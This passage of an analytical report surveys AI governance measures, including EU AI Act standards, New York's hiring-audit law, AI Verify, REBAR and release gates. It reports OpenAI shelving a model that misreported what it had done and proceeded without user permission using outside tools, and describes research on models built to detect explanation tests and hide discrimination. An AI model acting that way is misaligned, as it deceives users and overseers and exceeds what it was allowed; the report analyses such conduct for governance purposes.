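The Omnibus also changed the content of several duties. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but they now have to take measures to support its development. A company whose staff learned nothing from a course could have failed the old duty, but it can probably meet the new one by offering the course. Stakeholders had told lawmakers that the stricter version did not suit every company and particularly burdened small ones.

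Comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use it to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus makes such measures easier by extending this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems, under strict safeguards and only where strictly necessary.

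The ban that took effect on 2 December covers AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system is not meant for this, but could foreseeably be used for it, needs "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". The Omnibus's introductory text gives examples such as data cleaning, training the model to refuse, filters, usage restrictions and a procedure for acting on complaints. Under that text, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, so showing only that a filter was installed would not be enough.

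### One harmonised standard

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the legal duties that the standard covers. A standard could therefore give exact meaning to words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative".

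In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in October 2025 they decided to skip the formal vote on a draft if the earlier consultation went well. They would then address the consultation comments in the next version, so a standard could gain legal effect with faults that commenters had already pointed out. CEN and CENELEC call this measure exceptional and temporary.

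The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and specifies a quality management system for providers under Article 17 of the EU AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives 14 October as the date it became applicable. A provider that follows it can now earn the presumption of conformity for its procedures. The other standards were still in development in October, so there is no harmonised standard yet for testing accuracy, robustness or bias.

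CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that EN 18286 also addresses human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. The standard treats them as part of how a company manages its work. Many companies may not need the whole standard, because most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and the Omnibus lets these enterprises set up a quality management system in a simplified way.

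For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested a standard by October. It refers providers to a code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of conformity.

How standards committees work matters because the metric they choose can decide which products pass, and many of their members come from industry. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Commission had been asked to make sure the standards bodies are more open. The request came from an inquiry in which the Ombudsman asked how the Commission reviews the drafting of AI standards, and how transparent and inclusive the process is.

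### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Many companies already advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI. The standard requires a company to set objectives, assess risks and impacts, assign responsibilities and choose controls from a list. An auditor examines the company's documents and then checks whether people follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a yearly check.

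A management-system certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, not the AI itself. If the phishing platform's developer applied for one, the auditor might find a procedure for testing fairness, a named person responsible for it, and records of a test before every release. All of this could be in order even if the developer chose a metric that hides the platform's worst errors. A buyer should also read the certificate's scope, because it may cover one department or product line and leave out the one that made the platform.

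Other standards concern the model. ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes how to measure and report the performance of classification systems. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes mathematical methods for proving that a neural network's output stays stable when its input changes within a given range. Two laboratories can use standards like these to test the same model and compare results, but a buyer can't learn from the results whether anyone at the company acts on them.

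ISO/IEC 42001 is no substitute for EN 18286. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that ISO/IEC 42001 does not fully match the AI Act and so remains outside the EU's harmonised standards. In EN 18286, "quality" means compliance with the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies more freedom to set their own objectives, which may have more to do with their business than with the people their systems affect.

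### New York's mandatory metric

New York City put a specific metric into law. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city.

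The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of the group that scores above the median of all candidates instead of the selection rate. The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio, but the city sets no threshold. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 can publish it and keep using the tool, although the employer may then face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

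An impact ratio calculated at the median score can miss a disparity among the top-scoring candidates. In an invented example, a tool scores 200 men and 200 women, and 104 men and 96 women score above the median. The rates are 52 and 48 per cent, so the impact ratio is 0.92. But the employer interviews only the top 40 candidates, of whom 30 are men and 10 are women. At that cut-off, the rates are 15 and 5 per cent and the ratio is 0.33. The published ratio would still be 0.92, which is correct for the median but not for the cut-off the employer uses.

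Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, and the students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that a person, not the software, makes their decisions, in which case the law would not apply to them. An outsider cannot tell these cases from violations, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

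In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline to test the complaints procedure, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the department.

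The small number of complaints is unsurprising, because candidates can't complain about a tool they never hear of, and the employers most likely to break the law are also the least likely to send a notice. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool, since anyone could then see which employers had failed to do so.

Local Law 144 shows that a city can require a uniform technical metric. But the requirement depends on organisational measures that the city did not put in place, such as a reliable way to find out who uses the tools and an agency that looks for violations itself.

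### AI Verify and capAI

Singapore's AI Verify framework assesses both the system and the organisation. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched it in 2022, and the AI Verify Foundation now maintains it. The framework covers 11 principles, including fairness, robustness, accountability and human oversight. For each principle, a company completes process checks, in which it answers questions about its procedures and notes the evidence for each answer. It can also run technical tests on its model for fairness, explainability and robustness.

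To test fairness, AI Verify's software calculates error rates for different groups, and a decision tree helps the company choose the metric. A process check then establishes whether the company recorded its reasons for that choice. The report includes both the test results and the process check. AI Verify does not award a pass or fail, and the AI Verify Foundation does not promise that a tested system is free of risk or bias.

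The first software could test only models that predict or classify. The Foundation has since released a second toolkit, Project Moonshot, which runs benchmarks and adversarial tests on language models. In 2025 the framework's process checks were extended to generative AI. Companies usually run the tests themselves, so a customer still has to trust them not to leave out unfavourable results.

An early European scheme also combined the two kinds. *capAI* (2022), by researchers in Oxford and Bologna, is a procedure for checking a system against the AI Act, which was then only a draft. It follows a system through design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement, and produces three documents:

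- An internal review protocol records how the organisation prevents, responds to and repairs failures. It is confidential, but the organisation may disclose it in a legal dispute.
- A summary datasheet describes the system's purpose, functions and performance for the EU's public database.
- An optional external scorecard tells customers about the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

The review protocol requires the organisation to write down its decisions about trade-offs. *capAI* gives the example of car insurance, where women are safer drivers on average but an insurer may not use gender to set the price.

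The procedure rests on the premise that an organisation with a standard, auditable process can avoid the most common failures. This is plausible, but a good process can still lead to a bad outcome, as with the invented incident team. *capAI* is also out of date as a guide to the law. Version 1.0 appeared more than two years before the final Act, so a company that uses it today would have to recheck every legal requirement.

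### Readiness through dialogue

AIOLIA's ethics readiness levels are named after technology readiness levels, which NASA devised to describe how close an invention is to practical use. Adomaitis, Israel-Jost and Grinbaum describe the method in *Ethics Readiness of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An ethics expert and the technical team work through a questionnaire that branches according to their answers, and the result places the system at one of four levels. Adomaitis and colleagues tried the method on a program that draws suspects' faces for the police and on an industrial robot that works alongside people.

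The level helps a team track its progress, but the main purpose is the conversation. CORDIS describes it as a semi-structured dialogue that can inspire improvements to the design. For the phishing platform, an ethics expert might ask what happens when a manager demands to see a score, which a test of the model would not cover. An engineer might then realise that nobody had planned for this and add an access rule.

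The weakness of this approach is reliability. Another ethics expert might ask different questions and reach a different level, and a confident engineer might make a weak system sound better than it is. AIOLIA could measure reliability by having two pairs of experts assess the same systems separately and comparing the levels. Until then, the levels are reasonable for comparing a system with its own earlier versions but poor for comparing two products.

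### Readiness by calculation

In *REBAR*, by contrast, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) calculate an "autonomy readiness level" from thousands of simulated runs, without a discussion of each system. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work. *REBAR* adapts the VCIO model and divides five principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables. An observable might be whether a drone recognises a vehicle in at least half of the camera images that contain one.

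Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100 that depends on conditions such as rain, fog and altitude. The easiest condition sets the difficulty, so a drone that flies high at dusk in very light rain gets credit only for coping with very light rain. If the drone passes, its score is the difficulty of that observable. The score for a group of observables is the lowest score among those the drone passed, and a separate "confidence" figure is the share it passed.

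The table shows an odd consequence of the rule. The first two rows are Diller and colleagues' example, which has three observables with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. The last row applies their rule to an invented run with worse results.

| | Difficulty 30 | Difficulty 80 | Difficulty 50 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |
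| Invented run | Fail | Pass | Fail | 80 | 33% |

The drone's score rises as it fails more tests, because each failure removes a low number from the comparison. Diller and colleagues chose this rule to keep successes and failures separate. They average the first two runs to a score of 40 with 83 per cent confidence. A reader who looks at both figures will not be misled, but one who sees only the score could mistake the worst run for the best.

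A test's detailed results are more useful than its overall score. In 215 simulated configurations, Diller and colleagues tested a drone that searches an area for military targets. It classified objects well and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilian bystanders, even in easy conditions, and the researchers conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. A single score for the whole mission could have hidden this failure.

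REBAR can repeat the same test on a new version of the drone more precisely than a dialogue can. Its creators acknowledge that the breakdown into observables takes a lot of expert work, and that a simulation cannot measure some things, such as the reliability of a physical kill switch.

The simulation also has a validity problem because it covers only the drone. Diller and colleagues define "responsible" in terms of users who exercise judgement and care, and "equitable" in terms of organisations that take deliberate steps against bias. The simulation can show that the drone marks targets near civilians, but not whether a commander would read the warning and keep the drone on the ground.

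### What a single score loses

Some schemes go further and combine technical and organisational results in one figure, which suits a buyer who has to compare many products. In an invented example, two hiring tools are rated out of 100:

| | Technical tests | Process checks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| Tool B | 90 | 50 | 70 |

The average does not show who has to act. Tool A needs better engineering, while tool B's provider needs better procedures. Which tool is better also depends on the buyer. An employer with strong procedures of its own can make up for some of tool B's weaknesses by training its recruiters and handling appeals, but it can do much less about a model that makes too many mistakes.

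The two figures also rest on different evidence. The 50 for tool A's technical tests may come from thousands of test cases, while the 90 for its process checks may come from a manager's answers and a folder of documents. Averaging them makes the weaker evidence look as solid as the stronger. A scheme could produce a simple label by setting a minimum score for each part and publishing the lower result, but it should still show both scores.

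### Toolkits that recommend faulty metrics

A scheme that keeps its results separate can still recommend bad metrics. *Risky Analysis* (2023), by the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, examined 18 AI governance tools, such as toolkits and guidance from governments and international organisations. More than 38 per cent of them mentioned, recommended or used at least one method that the group considered faulty.

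One was the four-fifths rule, which American regulators devised as a rough first check for discrimination in hiring. Toolkits had extended it to other countries and uses without evidence that it worked there. The others were LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining a model's decisions. They change the inputs slightly, rerun the model and estimate how much each input contributed.

Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) how a developer could hide discrimination from these two explanation methods, which test a model on altered inputs. The altered inputs often look unlike real cases, so a model can learn to recognise them. The researchers built models that discriminated by race on real cases but not on altered ones, and the explanations failed to reveal the discrimination. Volkswagen's software similarly detected emissions tests and reduced the cars' emissions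 during them.

SHAP may still help an engineer acting in good faith find a fault in a model, and the four-fifths rule can prompt a closer look at a hiring tool. These methods do harm when an official toolkit presents them as proof, because a company can then follow the government's advice and honestly report that it has checked for bias, even if bias remains.

No one appears to have repeated the count since 2023, so it is hard to say whether the toolkits have improved. At least some of the criticised methods remain in official tools. AI Verify's software still includes SHAP for its explainability test, and New York still requires the ratio behind the four-fifths rule. Toolkit makers could reduce the risk by listing, beside each metric, the situations in which researchers have tested it and its known failures.

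## Comparing, choosing and combining the two kinds

An organisation can accept an imperfect metric if another measure catches the problems it misses. Technical and organisational measures can often back each other up because they tend to fail for different reasons. The table compares them, with examples from the phishing platform in the last row.

| | Technical measures | Organisational measures |
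|---|---|---|
| What an assessor examines | Data, model, output or interface | Roles, rules, training and people's decisions |
| Who does the work | Mainly engineers | Mainly managers, HR and legal staff |
| When | Before a release, and automatically during use | From purchase to retirement, at fixed reviews and whenever a case comes up |
| Evidence | Test results, settings and logs | Dated minutes, case files and interviews |
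| How repeatable the result is | High, given the same model version, data and code | Lower, because two auditors may judge the same file differently |
| Time span | The version and data that somebody tested | Months or years, as long as people keep it up |
| How it can succeed while the principle fails | The error rates are equal, but managers punish only the field staff whom the tool flags | The committee reviews every release on time, but approves a model that mislabels field staff |

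Bayerl and colleagues write that organisational measures in particular guard against longer-term risks. To prevent deskilling, for example, AIOLIA's partners proposed ongoing training and certificates that staff have to renew. To stop a system from gradually becoming unethical or unlawful, they proposed ethics reviews of new features and regular policy reviews.

One reason for this pattern is that test results go out of date. Chatham House, a British policy institute, made this point in an essay written before the EU adopted the AI Act. A dataset with no evident harmful bias can become unrepresentative when the population changes, and somebody then has to notice and order a new test.

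Pressure from management is another risk that can build up slowly. In the car-safety case, 80 per cent of the experts the partners surveyed believed management could misuse the AI tool to put productivity and speed ahead of safety. The partners proposed an oversight committee to protect engineers from this pressure, which no test of the tool could do.

Still, this is only a tendency. A program that recalculates error rates every night can run for years, while a committee may stop meeting when its chair leaves. Bayerl and colleagues also drew the pattern from what partners wrote on forms, so it reflects which measures people intend for the long term rather than which ones last.

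### Does the division hold?

People can classify a measure by where it sits or by who does the work, and the two methods may give different results. The phishing partners wanted the platform's screens to use neutral wording, such as "current exposure level" instead of "weak user". They listed this as an organisational measure, but wording is part of the interface, which would make it technical. In the car-safety case, the partners listed an update to the company's quality-management tools and documentation as technical, although much of that work is organisational.

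A small change of wording can also change the label. An early list by Bayerl and colleagues includes a measure under which users "are not penalised for rejecting, ignoring or questioning system suggestions", and labels it ORG. The Portfolio of Measures by Prégent and Grinbaum requires that the AI system not penalise users, and labels the measure TECH. Software can penalise users by making them click through extra screens, but a manager can also penalise them with a bad appraisal, which the later version no longer clearly covers.

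The totals also differ between the cases and the Portfolio. The six cases produced 101 technical measures and 74 organisational ones, but the Portfolio, which grew out of the same cases, has 38 entries labelled TECH, 61 labelled ORG and 20 labelled BOTH. For accountability, the cases had 12 technical measures and 10 organisational ones, while the Portfolio has 11 ORG entries, two BOTH and no TECH. The project rewrote many entries in between, so labelling does not explain the whole difference. Still, neither set of totals is good evidence that a principle is mainly a job for engineers or for managers.

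Other classifications use more than two categories. The OECD's catalogue sorts tools into technical, procedural and educational categories. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has four groups of controls: organisational, people, physical and technological. The table applies these two schemes and the technical/organisational division to the phishing platform. The placements are an interpretation.

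| Measure | AIOLIA | OECD | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule on who may see individual scores | Organisational | Procedural | Organisational |
| Permission settings that enforce the rule | Technical | Technical | Technological |
| A course for managers on what a score means | Organisational | Educational | People |
| Placing screens so that passers-by cannot read them | No obvious place | No obvious place | Physical |

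A separate category for education makes it easier to spot an employer that has written a rule but has not taught it to anyone. The physical group covers risks that AIOLIA's partners could easily overlook, such as a score on a screen in an open-plan office, which people without access rights can see.

AIOLIA's BOTH label lets a measure that needs engineers and managers count as both technical and organisational, but it doesn't show who has to do what. In one Portfolio entry, predefined thresholds trigger "automated intervention, human escalation, or system interruption". An organisation could tick this entry because its software sends alerts, even if nobody has the job of reading them. ISO/IEC 27001 lists the rules for access control and the technical restriction as separate controls, so an auditor can find one in place and the other missing. A team using the BOTH label could likewise write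 a separate check for each part, and another for the handover between them.

### Choosing a few measures from many

No organisation can put all 119 entries into practice, and Prégent and Grinbaum's exercises usually allow only eight. They list five criteria for choosing between measures, which are effectiveness, feasibility, cost, implementation burden and effects on other requirements. Bayerl and colleagues add that measures should be proportionate to the system's scale and risk, and each should have a clear owner.

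Ranking measures one at a time can give the wrong answer, because some are useful only together. In an invented example, the employer has 15 working days to spend on making the phishing platform fairer.

| Option | Working days | Unfair decisions avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| A fairness test before each release | 10 | 0 |
| A person with the authority to stop a release | 5 | 2 |
| A course for managers | 15 | 6 |
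| The test and the person together | 15 | 12 |

Alone, the test achieves nothing because nobody has to act on the result, and the person achieves little because they have to rely on complaints. A team that ranked the three measures separately would put the test last and might well spend all its time on the course, which prevents half as many unfair decisions as the test and the person together. It is therefore better to compare combinations of measures than single ones.

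Employers rarely have figures like those in the last column. They usually know the cost and the burden much better than the effect, which biases their choice towards cheap measures that may do nothing. A team can reduce this bias by writing down what it expects each package to achieve and checking after six months. It should also treat some effects on other principles as limits, not as drawbacks to weigh up. For example, it should reject a measure that would require the employer to read private email unlawfully, however little the measure costs.

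The chosen set should also serve more than one purpose. Bayerl and colleagues found that the measures in the six cases variously detect harm, prevent it, remedy it or aim at a positive benefit. A set of only preventive measures, however good, would leave a wrongly flagged employee with no way to get the flag removed.

The choice of measures also depends on who takes part. The phishing partners expected data scientists to choose technical solutions and lawyers to choose governance, and Prégent and Grinbaum saw a similar pattern in their training pilots. People with a legal background quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with robustness and safety. Policymakers and people from civil society often started with discrimination and well-being. A group can use these differences by having each person choose measures alone before it meets, so that the most senior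 person's preferences do not decide the outcome.

### What people found hard in the training pilots

The pilots had 432 participants across eleven sessions between April and October 2026, including 250 engineering students in a single session in France. The others included members of research ethics committees, EU ethics experts, policymakers and 15 AI researchers and engineers. In a typical exercise, small groups identified the ethical issues in an invented project, matched them to ALTAI's requirements and chose measures from the Portfolio.

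Participants raised concerns easily but often got stuck when choosing measures to address them. The trainers therefore made matching concerns to ALTAI requirements an explicit step. Groups sometimes matched the same concern to different requirements, such as privacy or well-being, which could lead them to look for measures in different parts of the Portfolio.

Ethics reviewers found it hard to judge what was feasible and sometimes marked dozens of measures as urgent. Technical experts sometimes spent most of their time on one technical fault and overlooked the rest of the case. Beginners tended to draw all-or-nothing conclusions, such as rejecting a system because it carried a risk of bias.

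Conflicts between requirements were especially difficult. Participants could usually describe them only after choosing some measures, so the trainers moved this task to the end. The limit of eight measures helped because it forced people to give something up.

Prégent and Grinbaum collected feedback informally and did not measure what participants learned. The pilots are useful evidence of where people struggle, but they do not show that the training leads to better choices at work.

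### Audit logs against privacy

Prégent and Grinbaum give audit logs as an example of conflict, because logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. The problem is acute for the phishing platform, where an auditor checking a score thoroughly would want to see the emails, the psychometric profile and all earlier scores. An employer that kept all this would have a detailed file on every employee's weaknesses.

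Suppose the employer has 2,000 employees, scores them every month and at first plans to keep all the logs for five years. The team finds a compromise by writing down what the logs are for and keeping only what each purpose requires.

| Purpose | What the employer keeps | How long | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct a disputed score | The model version, the score and inputs such as average reply time, under a code instead of a name | Nine months, or until any appeal ends | An auditor, while the data protection officer holds the key to the codes |
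| Compare error rates between groups | Totals for each group and model version, for groups of at least 20 people | Five years | Auditors and employees' representatives |
| Detect misuse of scores | Who opened whose score, and when | Nine months, or until any investigation ends | The data protection officer |

The nine-month retention period gives employees six months to appeal and the employer three months to decide. It also reduces the number of individual scores the employer holds at any time from 120,000 to about 18,000. The platform deletes its copies of emails as soon as it has calculated the inputs. A leak could still affect all 2,000 employees, because somebody might also steal the key or recognise people from their data. But it would expose nine months of each person's history instead of five years.

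This compromise has drawbacks. Once the emails are deleted, an auditor cannot tell whether the platform calculated a reply time correctly, so the auditor should recalculate a random sample every month before the deletion. After nine months, nobody can reconstruct an individual score. This is fair only if employees receive their scores and learn the deadline for an appeal at the same time.

Records can be deleted early because few people will need to dispute a very old score, while keeping a long history puts everyone at risk. How early depends on how the employer works. If managers decide promotions once a year, they might misuse a flag from January in a December decision, after the platform has deleted the record needed to dispute it. The employer would then need to keep records for longer, and should write down why so that a later team can shorten the period if the promotion schedule changes.

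### How a release gate joins a test to a decision

The phishing partners described the technical and organisational parts of a release gate on separate forms. In the technical entry, software blocks a model if its performance for any group falls below a threshold. The organisational entry requires a fairness review before each major update and approval by a governance committee. The partners warned that people might bypass the fairness checks when deadlines are tight, which is a good reason to have the software enforce them.

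The gate still needs a person, because blocking a release is not always the safest choice. In an invented example, the gate blocks any version of the platform that wrongly flags more than 10 per cent of the field staff who are not vulnerable. The current version flags 14 per cent of them and the new one 11 per cent, so the gate blocks the new version and leaves the worse one in use. Somebody has to decide whether to allow the new version for a month, switch off scoring for field staff or stop using the platform. That person needs the authority to do so even if it delays the project, and should record the reasons.

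*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how engineers build ethical requirements into the routine work of releasing and running models. Several of the studies propose gates that block a model if the required evidence is missing, as well as if it fails a test. Without this rule, an engineer could pass the gate by skipping the test. One proposal adapts the gate to the risk, so that high-risk models need fairness tests, explainability checks and human approval, while others go through a lighter process.

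The review suggests that the organisational part is weaker. Relatively few studies propose concrete ways to assign responsibility or bring human decisions into the process, and it is often unclear who should define, check and maintain the requirements. Monitoring software can also send so many unhelpful alerts that staff ignore them or switch the software off. One system detected changes in incoming data within 18 seconds, but such speed is of little use if the person who has to decide what to do doesn't read the alert until a week later.

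Nirujan and colleagues' search terms included monitoring, logging and audit but not human oversight, which may partly explain why they found so little about it. The two reviewers also agreed poorly at first on which full papers to include (a Cohen's kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement), so another team might have selected a different set. A more reliable finding from the review is that many of the studies offer prototypes and few test them over long periods in real use.

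Nirujan and colleagues also describe how an intervention can distort a gate's metrics by preventing the event that would have shown whether a prediction was right. If the employer trains everyone the phishing platform flags, and they then resist the next simulated attack, the flags will look like mistakes even though the training worked. The employer can avoid this by testing employees after the platform has scored them but before any training starts.

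A gate can also help with a weakness of audits. Chatham House points out gaps in the processes for making sure that organisations change their algorithms, or how they use them, after an audit. When the audit is part of a gate, the new version cannot go ahead until somebody deals with the findings.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had been aiming for an October launch. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

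Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done. It would also go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. If OpenAI had averaged all the results into one score, the gains in ability could have hidden these losses.

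OpenAI confirmed that its newest model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The bar seems to have included a comparison with the previous model. This is practical because nobody has to agree on an acceptable amount of deception. But a company that tolerated a loss of one percentage point at every release could lose ten points over ten releases without failing the test, so it also needs a fixed limit.

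The case shows that a safety test can lead a company to give up a planned product. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so it may have given up less than it seems. To judge whether OpenAI has a dependable gate, an outsider would need to know who made the decision, whether the limits were fixed before the tests, and whether someone more senior could have overruled it. They would also want to see the results for models that passed, because a company can stop one bad model and still release others.

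### Pairing measures against stigma

The phishing partners made "non-stigmatising use" a component of fairness, meaning that an employee with a high score should get help rather than a bad reputation. Bayerl and colleagues list two technical and two organisational measures for it in their appendix. Each measure leaves a gap that another can fill.

| Measure | AIOLIA's label | What it would miss alone |
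|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to individual scores and show most people group figures | Technical | An HR officer with access tells a manager who is "high risk" |
| Let scores trigger only supportive steps, such as tailored training | Technical | A manager punishes someone outside the software |
| Present scores in neutral words, without red "danger" labels beside names | Organisational | Managers soon learn what a high "exposure level" means |
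| Forbid salary decisions or disciplinary action based on a score alone | Organisational | A manager sees the score and gives another reason for the decision |

Access control and the policy complement each other, because access control keeps scores from managers who might misuse them without leaving a trace, and the policy forbids misuse by people who have to see the scores. The partners expected managers to ask for rankings with names, so the policy should also state who can refuse these requests.

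Group figures need a rule of their own, because they can give individuals away. Suppose a team of four has an average score of 55. One member leaves, and the average of the other three is 45. If their scores have not changed, the manager can work out the score of the person who left:

4 × 55 − 3 × 45 = 85

If that person has moved to another department, the manager can pass the score on. A minimum group size makes the score harder to work out but not impossible, because the same subtraction works when a team of 21 shrinks to 20. The platform should round the averages and avoid publishing a new one after a single departure. Someone in the organisation has to choose these rules, and an engineer has to build them into the platform.

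Supportive steps and neutral wording should also be used together. If the platform sends flagged employees to a course called "remedial security training", and their colleagues see who attends, the course itself stigmatises them. The employer could offer the course to everyone and let the platform adjust the exercises privately. The employer should also test the screens and messages on employees, as the partners suggested, because the people who wrote them are poor judges of whether employees will find them shaming.

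An assessor can check the four measures separately by looking at permissions, automatic actions, screens and a sample of HR decisions. To check their combined effect, the employer can measure what share of the people who click on a simulated attack then report it themselves, since shamed employees may hide their mistakes. If the share falls from 40 to 25 per cent after scoring begins, something may be wrong even though every separate check was fine. The employer would then have to ask people what put them off reporting, because the employer cannot tell from the figure whether it was a screen, an automatic message or a remark by a manager.
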